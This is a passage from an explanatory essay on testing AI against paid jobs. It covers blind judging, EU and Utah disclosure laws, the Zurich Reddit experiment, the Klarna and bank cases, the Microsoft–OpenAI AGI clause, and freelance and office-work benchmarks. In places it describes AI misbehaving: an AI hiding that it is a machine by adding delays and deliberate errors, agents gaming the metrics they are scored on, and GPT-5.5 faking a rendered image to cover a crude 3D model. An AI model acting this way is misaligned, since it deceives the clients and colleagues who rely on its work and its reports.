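All this evidence concerns creative work, and the bias could differ in a job such as checking invoices. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) summarises research finding that people resist algorithms for tasks they consider subjective but welcome their advice in some other fields. People also quickly abandon an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake. In a month-long trial, one visible error could therefore count against a known machine more than against a person. Hiding whether the worker is a machine protects the result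 from bias in either direction.

Replacing the human judge with an AI wouldn't solve the problem. *The human-authorship halo* (Haverals, 2025) compared how 556 people and 13 AI models judged literary passages with true labels, false labels and no labels. Both groups favoured work labelled as human. In a second study with 14 models, the AI judges' bias was about 26 percentage points, whichever model had written the passage.

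Judges still guess who did the work when the label is removed. *Beauty Is Human* found that when people love AI-generated art, they think a human made it. A tester should therefore ask the judges who they think did the work. A judge who gives high ratings to work she believes is human isn't necessarily biased, because the quality of the work may have caused the belief.

The timing of the question matters too. *Beauty Is Human* cites evidence that people lower their rating of an image if they learn, after judging it blind, that AI made it. Mann's manager might likewise change her mind between choosing a worker and signing the contract. The tester should record her decision first, then ask her whether she thinks the worker is human, and only then tell her the answer.

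### Pretending takes a different skill

Blindness requires only that the judge not know whether the worker is a machine, whereas concealment requires the machine to act like a person. Ng complained that the Loebner contest rewarded imitated typing errors, and a concealed job trial would reward a wider range of such tricks. A bookkeeping system might reconcile a month's accounts in four minutes, but to avoid being identified as a machine it would have to wait several hours before returning them, stop work at weekends and perhaps leave in a small mistake. The employer would lose some of the machine's main advantages, and the test would underestimate what the machine can do.

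A machine might even get higher ratings by delaying delivery of its finished work, if people rate work more highly when it seems to have taken more effort. Todasco and Cesare asked participants how long the author had spent on a story. For the same stories, the typical guess was 148 minutes with the human label and 6 minutes with the AI label. People who guessed a longer time also tended to enjoy the story more. This is only a correlation, and people may instead assume that a story they enjoy took longer to write.

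Behaving like a person can also mean being less consistent, as a "labor market Turing test" published by the Inter-American Development Bank shows. The test, reported in *Documenting Differences Between Humans and AI in High-Stakes Decisions* (Abril, Rangel and Zanoni, 2025), compared the hiring decisions of human and AI recruiters. Despite its name, no employer hired an AI or judged how well it did a job.

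The researchers hired 277 freelance recruiters in Ecuador. For each of ten vacancies, from janitorial assistant to software developer, a recruiter chose between two applicants with similar qualifications. In most pairs, the applicants differed in gender, sexual orientation or whether they were Venezuelan migrants. The researchers then gave the same vacancies to four teams of 277 AI agents, all using GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. One team had only the task instructions, while another also imitated the backgrounds of the individual human recruiters. A third team, the "Clones", imitated those backgrounds too, but each agent saw only a limited set of the recruitment website's screens, matched to its human counterpart. The last team imitated a coin toss.

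Abril and colleagues scored every recruiter, human or AI, on how closely their choices matched those of a standard AI recruiter. They treated the standard AI's choices as the answer key and applied the statistical method that examiners use to estimate ability from answers to different questions. A higher score therefore meant that a recruiter's choices were more machine-like, not that they were better.

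| Team | Difference from the average human recruiter, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Task instructions only | 1.77 more machine-like |
| Imitating a recruiter's background | 1.53 more machine-like |
| Clones | 0.80 more machine-like |
| Coin toss | 0.30 less machine-like |

The coin-tossers were closer to the average human than any other AI team. To blend in, an AI recruiter would have to choose more randomly, which few employers would request. Abril and colleagues point out that random choice can be fair when two applicants are equally qualified, so the human recruiters may not have been careless. The experiment didn't measure how the applicants would have performed, so it can't show which recruiters were better. Telling the AI to imitate a person changed its choices but didn't make them match human ones.

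A machine posing as a human employee would also need paperwork. American employers must check documents that prove each new employee's identity and right to work, and they need a tax number to report wages. A machine has neither, so somebody would have to lend it an identity or forge one. The employer could avoid some of this by contracting with the company that supplies the worker, but the manager might still expect a video interview and a weekly meeting on camera. The developer could generate a face and a voice, but how convincing they are is unrelated to whether the machine can keep books.

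### Laws that require disclosure

Concealing that the worker is an AI would probably be illegal in the European Union. Article 50(1) of the AI Act requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), people must have this information by the first interaction. The duty covers AI agents, as well as systems that an organisation develops for its own use.

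The duty has applied since 2 August 2026. The law firm Cooley explains that amendments that came into force on 27 July extended the deadlines for high-risk AI systems but didn't postpone this duty. The European Commission (2026) gives a later date, 2 December 2026, for a separate duty to mark AI-generated content so that software can detect it, but only for systems that were on the market before August.

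Article 50(1) has two exceptions. One covers systems authorised by law to detect, prevent, investigate or prosecute crimes, unless the public uses them to report a crime. The other applies when it is obvious that the person is dealing with an AI, and the law firm William Fry calls this exception narrow. A concealed AI worker could hardly rely on it, because concealment is meant to keep people from noticing the AI. The act also exempts research and testing before a system reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions, which would very likely include a month of calls from real customers.

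Blind judgement is easier to reconcile with the law. AKOS, the Slovenian communications regulator, lists four conditions for an interactive AI system, including direct communication with a person. If a machine does the accounts and a tester passes them to a judge, the machine isn't communicating directly with the judge, so the duty probably wouldn't apply to the judge. It would still protect colleagues who exchanged messages with the machine. The Commission's guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle such questions.

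Under a 2024 Utah law, amended in 2025, a business that uses generative AI to deal with a consumer must disclose this if the consumer clearly asks. In some high-risk interactions, people in licensed occupations must disclose it even if nobody asks. If a caller asked "Daniel" whether he was a machine and he denied it, the company would break the law, whereas Operator 14 could comply by answering truthfully. The law protects consumers, so it wouldn't help a colleague who asked the same question.

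### Colleagues who didn't agree to take part

Even where the law allows concealment, the people working alongside the machine haven't consented to it. An experiment at the University of Zurich shows how they might react. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers tested how persuasive AI could be by using AI accounts to post more than 1,700 comments on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. Some accounts claimed to be a rape victim, a trauma counsellor or a Black man who opposed the Black Lives Matter movement.

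The researchers didn't tell the forum's moderators until they had finished. The moderators then made the experiment public and complained to the university, saying that the forum's rules banned undisclosed AI comments and that its users had not agreed to be experimented on. Reddit said it would take legal action. The university issued a warning to the lead researcher, and the team decided not to publish its results.

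The researchers argued that telling people in advance would have made the experiment unrealistic, and someone running a concealed job trial could say the same. But colleagues would have more reason to feel betrayed than people who had read a few comments. They might spend hours training "Daniel", cover a shift for him, or tell him about an illness in the family. Much of the anger on Reddit was about the invented life stories, and a month of small talk at work would require many more.

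A manager could consent to a blind test by agreeing to supervise six remote workers, knowing that some were machines but not which ones, much as patients in a drug trial agree to take either the drug or a placebo. Getting the same agreement from every colleague and customer would be harder. It is also unclear whether such a general warning would satisfy Article 50.

### When a person holds the job

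People have already held remote jobs in which AI did much of the work. These jobs avoid the problem of identity papers, but they are not economic Turing tests of the AI alone, because the employer is judging a human and a machine working together. The person decides which tasks to give the machine, attends the meetings and corrects the mistakes.

Suppose the machine gets 10 tasks in every 100 wrong, and a person notices and fixes nine of those errors. The employer sees one bad result in 100 and is happy to keep the worker. Without the person, the employer would see ten and might not want to keep the worker. Even a few minutes of the person's work a day could decide whether the machine passes the test.

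The pair may also perform differently when the employer can see how much the worker relies on the AI. For *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2026) hired 450 remote workers in the United States to sort images with AI recommendations. They could win a contract extension if an evaluator gave good feedback. Workers followed the recommendations less often when the evaluator could see how much they relied on them, and their performance fell as a result. A trial could therefore underestimate what the pair can do if it reveals how much the AI contributes, but without that information it can't show how much of the performance is due to the AI.

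### Telling the colleagues but not the judges

A tester can keep the judging blind without hiding the machine from anyone who deals with it. The broadband company could run three copies of the machine alongside three experienced operators for a month, and tell staff and callers which were which. It would assign calls at random so that no operator got all the easy ones. Judges who had never dealt with any of the six would then assess the work.

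A coordinator would choose 100 of the machines' calls and 100 of the operators' calls at random and give the judges transcripts in a mixed order. She would remove names, times and the opening announcement that the caller was speaking to an AI. The judges would mark whether each problem was solved and each refund was correct, and say whether they would keep an operator who worked like this. Because they wouldn't see when a task was finished, the machine wouldn't need to work slowly. The company could report speed and cost separately.

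After giving their verdicts, the judges would guess which calls the machines had handled. A judge who guessed at random would get about 100 out of 200 right, and seldom more than 114. If a judge got 150 right, the blinding would have failed for that judge, and the tester should report this with the result. Rewriting all the transcripts in the same style might hide which operators were machines, but it would also remove evidence of how politely each operator spoke.

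Callers who know they are talking to a machine may behave differently, for instance by immediately demanding a person, which could reveal the machine to the judges and lower its score. Colleagues might also make less effort. In the slogan experiment by Nikolova and colleagues, the AI label reduced the share of people who offered their own slogan by 3.4 percentage points, compared with an average of about 26 per cent. The Dutch participants accounted for most of this effect. But a company that has to disclose its machines will also get these reactions after the trial, so it needs to know about them before hiring one.

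The judges would still miss anything not in the transcripts, such as whether an operator warned a colleague about an angry customer. The manager who worked with all six, knowing which were machines, could give her own verdict, and the company could publish it beside the judges' blind one. If the two differed, she might be biased against machines, or she might have noticed something the judges couldn't see. A blind reading of a marriage counsellor's notes would miss much of the job, because clients may care a great deal about who is listening.

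## Are job tests easier to verify?

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, has dismissed claims that AGI is near as hype and "benchmark-hacking". According to The Decoder, which cites the technology news site The Information, he thinks the real test is whether the world economy grows by 10 per cent a year. Anyone could check that figure, but only after AI had transformed the economy. A job test is meant to provide evidence sooner that is still hard to dispute.

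The case for this has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A job leaves records that an outsider can inspect, such as a contract, payments and a renewal.
2. An employer loses money by keeping a bad worker, and so has a reason to judge well.
3. Developers can't train an AI on real work in advance, as they can on a published benchmark.
4. A pass is therefore harder to fake or dispute than a benchmark score or a claim about the machine's inner abilities.

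The strongest argument that job tests are easier to verify is that they are harder to fake. A developer can run a benchmark on its own model, choose the settings and decide which scores to publish. To fake a job test, it would have to deceive a manager who sees the work every day, can ask for something new at any moment, and will stop paying if the work is bad. A sceptic can also get another company to hire the same AI. A claim that a machine truly understands what it reads can't be checked in a similar way, because people don't agree on what would settle it.

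### Records that outsiders can't see

In July 2025, the Commonwealth Bank of Australia told the Finance Sector Union that it would cut 90 jobs. It planned to replace 45 of them with an AI voice bot on its customer enquiry line, according to American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure*. The bank said the bot had reduced the number of calls its staff had to take. Staff said calls were increasing and the bank was offering overtime to cope, according to the union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong*.

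A bank knows how many calls it gets, so a table of figures could have settled the dispute. According to the union, the bank kept refusing to be open about the figures, and the union took it to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal. The records existed, as the first premise requires, but testing the bank's claim took a legal dispute.

A tester could avoid this by having the employer agree beforehand to publish certain figures. Publishing the work itself would be harder, because recordings of calls contain customers' names and debts, and a company's accounts contain things its competitors would like to know. An auditor could read them in confidence, but everyone else would have to trust the auditor.

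Even complete records of contracts and pay wouldn't show who did the work. A remote AI worker's replies usually come from its developer's computers, and the developer could have a person read the difficult ones before they go out. If passing the test would help the developer raise billions of dollars from investors, it could easily justify spending $10,000 on a month of secret help. The tester can't prevent this by disconnecting the AI from the internet, because the AI needs the connection to do its job.

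Someone checking for hidden human help could ask for complete logs, put an observer in the developer's office and look at how long each reply took. If the machine answers a question about a 20-page contract in three seconds, nobody helped it with that answer, but a 20-minute delay could mean that it was working through the problem or waiting for a person. These checks would make cheating harder, but the result would then depend on the observer and the logs as well as on the employer's verdict.

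### An employer with money at stake

Klarna had good reason to judge its chatbot accurately, since unhappy customers could shop elsewhere. By 2024, its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, was boasting that the company had used AI to shrink from 3,800 employees to 2,000, according to Gizmodo. He attributed the fall to people leaving, not to layoffs. Klarna claimed that the chatbot had handled two-thirds of customer service conversations in its first month and was doing the work of 700 agents.

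In May 2025, Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that quality had suffered. *Klarna Grapples with AI-Led Customer Service* (Fisher, 2025) quotes him as saying that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor". Klarna started recruiting again after a pause of more than a year. *Klarna Reverses AI Customer Service Overhaul* (Mousicos, 2025) reports that Siemiatkowski denied this was a reversal on AI and described it as a change of priorities. Klarna had never stopped depending on people. PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* mentions "the few thousand human agents" to whom it was still outsourcing work.

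Siemiatkowski's explanation is a problem for the second premise. An employer with money at stake has a reason to ask whether a worker is profitable, which isn't quite the same as asking whether the worker is good. Klarna could see its savings immediately, while the effects of poor service came later and were harder to measure. An executive who has told investors that his company puts AI first also has a reason to see the chatbot as a success.

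The Commonwealth Bank discovered its mistake much faster. The Market Online's *‘Not redundant’: CBA walks back AI-led job cuts after workload misfire* (2025) reports that the bank had expected the bot to reduce calls by 2,000 a week, but calls went up. By 21 August, about a month after announcing the cuts, the bank had reversed them and was letting the 45 workers choose between staying and taking a voluntary payoff. It confirmed to Information Age that it had been wrong to declare the jobs redundant.

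| | Klarna | Commonwealth Bank |
|---|---|---|
| What the AI was supposed to replace | The work of 700 agents, by Klarna's count | 45 jobs |
| What went wrong | Lower quality of service | More calls, when the bank expected fewer |
| Time before the company changed course | Over a year | About a month |

The difference probably has a lot to do with what each company could count. Too many calls cause queues and overtime within days, but a customer who gets a poor answer may say nothing and stop using the company six months later. A union also challenged the bank's figures. So an employer's verdict is most reliable in jobs where bad work quickly causes a visible problem, and least reliable in jobs such as financial advice, where a client may not discover bad advice for 20 years.

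Neither company ran a job test. The bank misjudged how many people it needed, but its bot may have answered every call it took well. Calls might also have risen even more without the bot. Two cases also don't show how often employers get this wrong, because reporters are more likely to write about an embarrassing reversal than about a replacement that works. *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again* (Ivanova, 2025) reports broader evidence from an IBM survey, in which only one in four AI projects delivered the promised return. Judging by the headline figure, most of those projects don't appear to have involved replacing whole jobs, but the survey suggests that companies with their own money at stake are often too optimistic about AI.

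### When checking costs more than the work

Judging work well also takes an employer's time. In *Import AI 447*, Clark describes the model behind Catalini and colleagues' warning about checking as a race between two costs. The cost of automating a task falls exponentially, while the cost of verifying the result stays high because people have to do it and can't read or think much faster than they do now.

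A bookkeeping trial could reach the wrong verdict if the manager can't check enough of the work. Suppose a person processes 1,000 invoices a month and the manager checks 100 of them, or one in ten. An AI processes 10,000, but the manager still has time to check only 100, or one in a hundred. If the AI gets one invoice in 200 wrong, it makes about 50 mistakes that month, and there is a 60 per cent chance that the manager finds none in her sample and keeps the AI in good faith.

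Catalini and colleagues worry that agents might learn to satisfy whatever their employers measure without doing what the employers want, a problem worse than random mistakes. They call this "counterfeit utility". If a call centre measures how quickly operators close complaints, an AI might close them without solving anything. The company's figures would then improve while its service got worse, and the AI would pass a trial that relied on those figures.

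Clark, who co-founded Anthropic, enjoyed the paper but thought that parts of it read like AI-generated text and that the economic theory seemed to be there more for show than to support the argument. The basic point doesn't depend on the theory, because the invoice example needs only arithmetic. A tester can pay for far more checking than an ordinary employer would, for example by having two accountants check every invoice. But that makes the test more expensive, and the verdict would come mostly from the accountants, whose own money isn't at stake.

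### Training for the job

Job tests are clearly better than benchmarks at ruling out memorised answers. A model that has seen a benchmark's answers may be able to repeat them without being able to solve a similar problem. A real job largely prevents this because new work arrives after the model has been trained. For example, the invoices that a supplier will send in November can't be in the training data of a model finished in October.

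However, many job tasks are repetitive, such as processing monthly invoices. A developer can collect 100,000 old customer calls or several years of a company's accounts and train a model on an occupation's typical tasks. As in Mann's trial, this is fair preparation for that one job, but a developer could mislead people by presenting success as a sign of general ability. Ng's undisclosed assignments make it harder to train for the test, although developers could train on the most common tasks of many office jobs at once.

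On Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events, one commenter was "pretty sure" that a developer could already pass a demanding test of AGI by training existing models further for it. He offered no evidence and allowed that the result might be too slow or too expensive. Even so, a pass may reflect a developer's preparation for the test, and the lack of a pass doesn't show that AI couldn't do it when nobody has tried.

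Developers can also choose the employer and publish only their successes, as they could with repeated runs of Suleyman's test. If managers would keep an AI only 30 per cent of the time, trials at ten companies would give it a 97 per cent chance of being kept at least once. The contract, payments and renewal from a successful trial would all be genuine, so checking them would not reveal the failures. The tester would have to register every trial publicly before it starts.

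### How many trials would be enough?

Employers don't keep every human contractor either, because some are bad at the job and others do it well but have an unreasonable manager. Suppose managers keep 70 per cent of human contractors after a month, but would keep only 40 per cent of the copies of some AI. That AI is clearly worse, yet it would still have a 40 per cent chance of passing a single trial. It is easy to verify that an AI passed once, but one pass is weak evidence of how well it can do the job.

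To show that the AI is about as good as people, the tester could use a non-inferiority trial, which medical researchers use to check that a new drug isn't much worse than an old one. She first has to decide how much worse the AI is allowed to be, which here is 10 percentage points. She then randomly assigns people to some jobs and copies of the AI to others, and compares how many of each the managers keep. With that limit, an AI that managers would keep 60 per cent of the time ought to fail.

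She also has to decide how often she is willing to be wrong. By convention, an AI that is exactly 10 points worse should have only a 5 per cent chance of passing, and one that is as good as people should have an 80 per cent chance. The number of trials in each group is then approximately:

*n* = (*a* + *b*)² × [*h*(1 − *h*) + *m*(1 − *m*)] ÷ (*d* + *m* − *h*)²

Here *h* is the share of humans that managers keep, *m* is the share of machines, and *d* is the limit of 0.10. The numbers *a* and *b* come from the normal distribution and are 1.645 for the 5 per cent risk and 0.842 for the 80 per cent chance. If managers really keep 70 per cent of both groups:

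*n* = (1.645 + 0.842)² × (0.21 + 0.21) ÷ 0.10² ≈ 260

The tester needs 260 trials of the AI and 260 of people for one occupation. If managers kept 182 of the people (70 per cent), they would have to keep the AI in at least 174 of its trials for it to pass.

The number depends heavily on the limit and on how good the AI really is:

| Limit on how much worse the AI may be | Share of AIs that managers would really keep | Trials needed in each group |
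|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 70% | 65 |
| 10 points | 75% | 110 |
| 10 points | 70% | 260 |
| 5 points | 70% | 1,039 |
| 10 points | 65% | 1,082 |

At one month each, the 520 trials add up to more than 43 years of work. Suppose each worker costs $4,000 a month, and the employer pays the same for the AI so that a low price doesn't sway the manager. Wages come to $2.08 million. If managers spend 10 extra hours on each trial at $50 an hour, their time adds $260,000, bringing the total to about $2.3 million. Three-month trials would cost about $7 million, and one-month trials in 100 occupations about $234 million.

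A large AI company could afford this, and the employers would get useful work for much of the money. It would be harder to find 520 employers with the same kind of vacancy who would let a tester randomly assign them a person or a machine. The tester could use fewer employers and run several trials at each, but then one manager's dislike of machines would affect several results, and the tester would need more trials to make up for it. All the trials should also use the same version of the AI, which rules out spreading them over several years.

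A tester who wants to estimate the wage-weighted share can save money by sampling occupations and running only one trial in each. This can show how the AI does across the economy, but not whether it can do any particular job. It also needs a human comparison. If managers keep the AI in half of the trials, that figure understates the share of paid work it can do, because they would have kept only 70 per cent of people.

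### A contract that depended on AGI

For seven years, Microsoft and OpenAI had a practical reason to want a verifiable definition of AGI. Their 2019 contract allowed OpenAI to cut off Microsoft's access to its technology if OpenAI's board determined that the company had achieved AGI. *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (TechYes, 2026) reports that the contract became public only as evidence in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. The contract defined AGI in almost the same words as OpenAI's charter.

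OpenAI stood to gain a great deal of money by declaring AGI early, and Microsoft stood to lose a great deal. Some Microsoft executives thought the clause "arbitrary and unenforceable", according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited by Futurism, but the company was so far behind in AI that it signed anyway. OpenAI executives later discussed declaring AGI by releasing a coding agent better than an advanced human programmer. Such an agent would outperform people in one occupation, far short of most valuable work.

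In 2023, when Microsoft invested another $10 billion, the companies added a second definition called "sufficient AGI". It depended on whether OpenAI's systems could generate the maximum profits its early investors were entitled to. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes The Information's report that these profits came to about $100 billion. Most of this was Microsoft's share. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) confirms from court documents that Microsoft was aiming for a $92 billion return on an investment of about $13 billion.

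Accountants can audit the profits a company has made, but OpenAI's systems only had to be *capable* of generating the $100 billion, as The Decoder points out. To verify that, someone would have had to forecast OpenAI's sales, costs and competitors for years ahead, and OpenAI and Microsoft could have argued about every assumption. They seem to have expected this, because OpenAI's board would decide but Microsoft had to approve the method.

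If the contract had required actual profits, the result would have been much easier to check but would have come very late. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* noted in December 2024 that OpenAI was losing money and didn't expect its first annual profit until 2029. A company can also earn $100 billion from a fairly ordinary product if enough people buy it. The figure was based on what investors had been promised, and nobody seems to have claimed that it marked a level of intelligence.

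The companies changed the procedure in October 2025. Microsoft (2025) announced that if OpenAI declared AGI, an independent panel of experts would have to verify it. Microsoft would keep its exclusive rights and its share of OpenAI's revenue until the panel did so. In the announcement, Microsoft didn't name the experts or explain how they would decide. The new terms also made the decision less important, because Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032 even if the panel confirmed AGI.

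| Agreement | What would count as AGI | Who would decide |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Outperforming humans at most economically valuable work | OpenAI's board |
| 2023 addition | Being capable of earning early investors about $100 billion | OpenAI's board, using a method that Microsoft approved |
| October 2025 | Not given in the announcement | OpenAI, subject to an independent panel |
| April 2026 | Apparently no longer relevant | Nobody |

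On 27 April 2026, the companies replaced these terms with dates. Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI's payments would continue until 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and that Microsoft's licence, no longer exclusive, would run until 2032. The announcement doesn't mention AGI. Willison infers that the clause has ended, and The Decoder reports the same. According to Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026), the panel no longer exists and OpenAI has no duty to announce AGI.

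This was the most valuable practical use anyone had found for an economic definition of AGI, and the two companies abandoned it before anyone had to apply it. They probably did so partly because AGI would be hard to verify. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that AGI won't have a clear arrival, a contract that depends on its arrival could easily lead to a lawsuit, whereas nobody can dispute when 2030 begins. But Exame notes that OpenAI also wanted to sell through other cloud providers and prepare to go public, so it might have renegotiated even with a perfect test of AGI.

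### Questions that have to resolve

People who bet on when AGI will arrive have a similar problem, because someone has to decide who won. Readers of the blog Astral Codex Ten tried to turn a forecast about AI doing 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs into a bet, but had trouble with the terms. In *Define AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge work*, one reader asks whether to count every worker or every type of job, and what it means to "replace" a worker.

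Many forecasting questions now use the idea of a drop-in remote worker, an AI that a company could put into a remote job much as it would a new employee. The writer Leopold Aschenbrenner popularised the term. One Manifold question is about the year such an AI will exist, and its creator told people not to bet until he had settled the criteria. For an AI to count, it must commonly make sense to use it instead of hiring someone. An AI that is slower and more expensive than a person won't count, for example, but one that is slower and much cheaper might.

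The creator also requires the AI to pass a long Turing test with expert judges, though he would disregard the result if they recognised the machine only because it was too fast or too clever. A commenter objected that an honest AI would fail by admitting what it was. The creator suggested that the human players could also claim to be machines, so that the admission wouldn't identify the AI. A tester could use the same method to keep a manager from learning which workers are human.

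Further down, someone proposes a simpler criterion: whether bosses hiring for remote jobs generally prefer AI to people. This is close to Mann's test on a national scale. It would be much easier to agree on than a definition of intelligence, but no statistics office publishes data on it, and the discussion then turns to what fraction of the remote workforce the criterion should cover. The creator says he will let someone else make the final decision if necessary, partly because he is betting on the question himself.

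Manifold's *Will we develop Leopold's 'drop-in remote AI workers' by end of 2027?* counts a system that a company uses only internally. This is fair as a test of capability, but outsiders might never learn the correct answer. Manifold's *Will AI automate all remote jobs* requires AI to have fully automated every remote job that doesn't legally need a person by 1 January 2027, using products on sale and in wide use. Anyone can settle that question by finding one person who still does such a job, but an AI that could do nine-tenths of them would not meet the standard.

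Metaculus, another forecasting site, relies more on scored tests. According to the Manifold discussion, one of its AGI questions requires a single system to pass a long Turing test, build a model car from the printed instructions, average at least 90 per cent on MMLU (multiple-choice exams in many subjects), and solve 90 per cent of the programming problems in a benchmark called APPS at the first attempt. The system must also be able to explain what it did, which is meant to exclude a collection of separate programs. These results would be fairly easy to check, but none of the tests requires the system to keep a job.

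The Remote Labor Index is a compromise between the two approaches. This benchmark, from the company Scale AI and the non-profit Center for AI Safety, measures the percentage of remote-work projects for which a "reasonable client" would accept the AI's work. Manifold's *In what year will Remote Labor Index automation rate reaches 80%?* resolves according to the official leaderboard, so instead of judging the work themselves, bettors have to trust graders who stand in for the client and have no money at stake. The benchmark could also change. Manifold's *What will be the best Remote Labor Index score*, which closes at the end of 2026, will use the newest version if the organisations release a comparable successor, so a harder set of projects could change who wins without any change in what AI can do.

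## What trials of AI on paid work have found

No run of Mann's or Ng's test has been published, so the best evidence about AI and paid work comes from benchmarks built from such work. Their results can look contradictory. In 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did at least as well as a human professional on 85 per cent of the tasks in one benchmark but only 6 per cent of the projects in another.

### Freelance projects

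The 6 per cent comes from the benchmark that Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues introduced in *Remote Labor Index* (2025). They took projects that freelancers had already completed for paying clients through the website Upwork. An AI agent gets the client's brief and files and must deliver the finished work. One client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a differently cut stone, and another wanted a 60-second animated advertisement for a tree-care company.

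Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* contains 240 freelance projects, which the researchers selected from 550. The freelancers charged an average of $633 per project and took an average of 29 hours, but the medians were $200 and 11.5 hours. The projects come from 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. The researchers left out physical work, projects whose results take a long time to appear, and anything that requires direct contact with the client. These exclusions rule out customer service and tutoring, so the benchmark doesn't test whether an AI could work in a call centre.

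Three trained evaluators act as the benchmark's "reasonable client" and vote on whether the agent's work satisfies the brief at least as well as the freelancer's. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. The evaluators know which work is the agent's because they use the freelancer's as the reference.

Scale Labs reports that evaluators agreed 94.4 per cent of the time. Chance alone could produce a similar figure, because almost every project failed when the benchmark came out. Two evaluators who each passed 3 per cent of projects at random would agree about 94 per cent of the time.

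The best agent at launch, Manus, passed 2.5 per cent of the projects. Of the failed projects, 46 per cent were of poor quality and 36 per cent were incomplete, for example because a video stopped too early. In others, the files were corrupt, or pictures of the same house showed different designs. Some projects failed for more than one of these reasons.

Later agents have done much better:

| Agent | Automation rate | Projects passed out of 240 |
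|---|---|---|
| Manus, best at launch in October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |

(Scale Labs says that it scores agents on the 230 projects it keeps private, but these percentages correspond to whole numbers of projects only if the total is 240.)

In mid-2026, The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reported that Fable 5, an Anthropic model, had completed 16.1 per cent of projects. With 240 projects, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points either way, so chance can't explain the rise from 2.5 per cent. Newer models such as GPT-6 Astra may well do better.

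Better working conditions may explain part of the improvement, though. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, report that the first agents had an hour for each project and little of the software they needed. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes giving agents running the three newest models up to 24 hours and a computer with more than 30 professional programs. A separate "critic" agent also checks the work as a demanding client would, and returns it for changes until it approves the work or the budget runs out. The published scores don't include an older model in the new set-up, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the models themselves.

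Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project. If every project had used the full budget, each one that passed would have cost about $950, more than the average freelancer charged. The real cost was probably lower, since most projects finished within the budget. But the client would also have to find the one good result among about five bad ones. Scale Labs counts a failed project as saving nothing when it measures cost savings, although the client would have paid for the attempt and would still have to hire someone.

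Bad work can be hard to spot. For a project that required a 3D model of a bathroom and realistic pictures of it, GPT-5.5 built a crude model and used an image generator to fake a good picture. A client would have to open the model to notice. The Center for AI Safety found that an AI judge often missed such problems:

| Model | Pass rate from human evaluators | Pass rate from the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
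| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The researchers had adjusted the judge so that its verdicts on earlier models matched the human pass rate, but it passed far too much of the new models' work. It still ranked the models in roughly the right order. The center suggests that judging this work requires the same skill with professional software that the agents lack.

### Tasks from 44 occupations

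The 85 per cent figure for GPT-5.5 comes from *GDPval*, a benchmark that Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) developed at OpenAI. Professionals from 44 occupations, with an average of 14 years' experience, wrote the tasks based on their own work. The occupations are in the nine sectors that contribute most to US gross domestic product.

Brand and Burnham count 1,320 tasks, 30 for each occupation. A task takes a person seven hours on average. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment company has to prepare a quote for a possible client, using a spreadsheet of prices and international standards found online. In another, a private investigator has to combine two field reports into a report on an insurance claim. Most of the tasks produce ordinary office documents.

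Experts compare the AI's work with a professional's, without knowing which is which, and choose the better one or call it a tie. The main score is the percentage of comparisons that the AI wins or ties. An AI exactly as good as the professionals would score a little over 50 per cent, because ties count in its favour.

At launch, Patwardhan and colleagues reported that the best models were approaching the experts' quality. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74 per cent, made up of 60 per cent wins and 14 per cent ties. In April, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* gave these results:

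| Model | Wins or ties against professionals |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.3% |

On these figures, experts usually think GPT-5.5's work is at least as good as an experienced professional's. But the score doesn't measure how bad the other 15 per cent is. A slightly clumsy quote and a quote with the wrong price would both count as losses, though only the wrong price might drive away a client.

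The judges also often disagree. Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check*, which summarises criticism from the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that human experts agreed 71 per cent of the time on a sample of the tasks. This makes any single comparison unreliable, but matters less for an average over hundreds.

Newer models may also have an unfair advantage on a few tasks. Brand and Burnham estimate that about 5 per cent of the tasks are set at a time that has now passed. One task is to analyse the energy market in the first half of 2025 as if it were still to come, but a model that can search the web can now look up what happened.

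OpenAI's later announcements make it harder to track how models compare with people over time. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) uses the company Artificial Analysis's version of the benchmark, which compares models only with each other. It gives them Elo ratings, as in chess, where the gap between two ratings predicts how often one player beats the other. Fable 5 was rated 1,760 and GPT-5.5 was rated 1,494, so the judge should prefer Fable 5's work to GPT-5.5's about 82 per cent of the time.

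This suggests that the newest models would do better against professionals than GPT-5.5 did. But an AI judged the original Artificial Analysis version, and the AI judge on the freelance projects was lenient, which is a reason for caution. Newer models also don't always do better. Artificial Analysis (2026) rated GPT-6 Astra about 45 points below the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra took 24 turns per task, compared with 45 for Sol, so it may have stopped working too soon.

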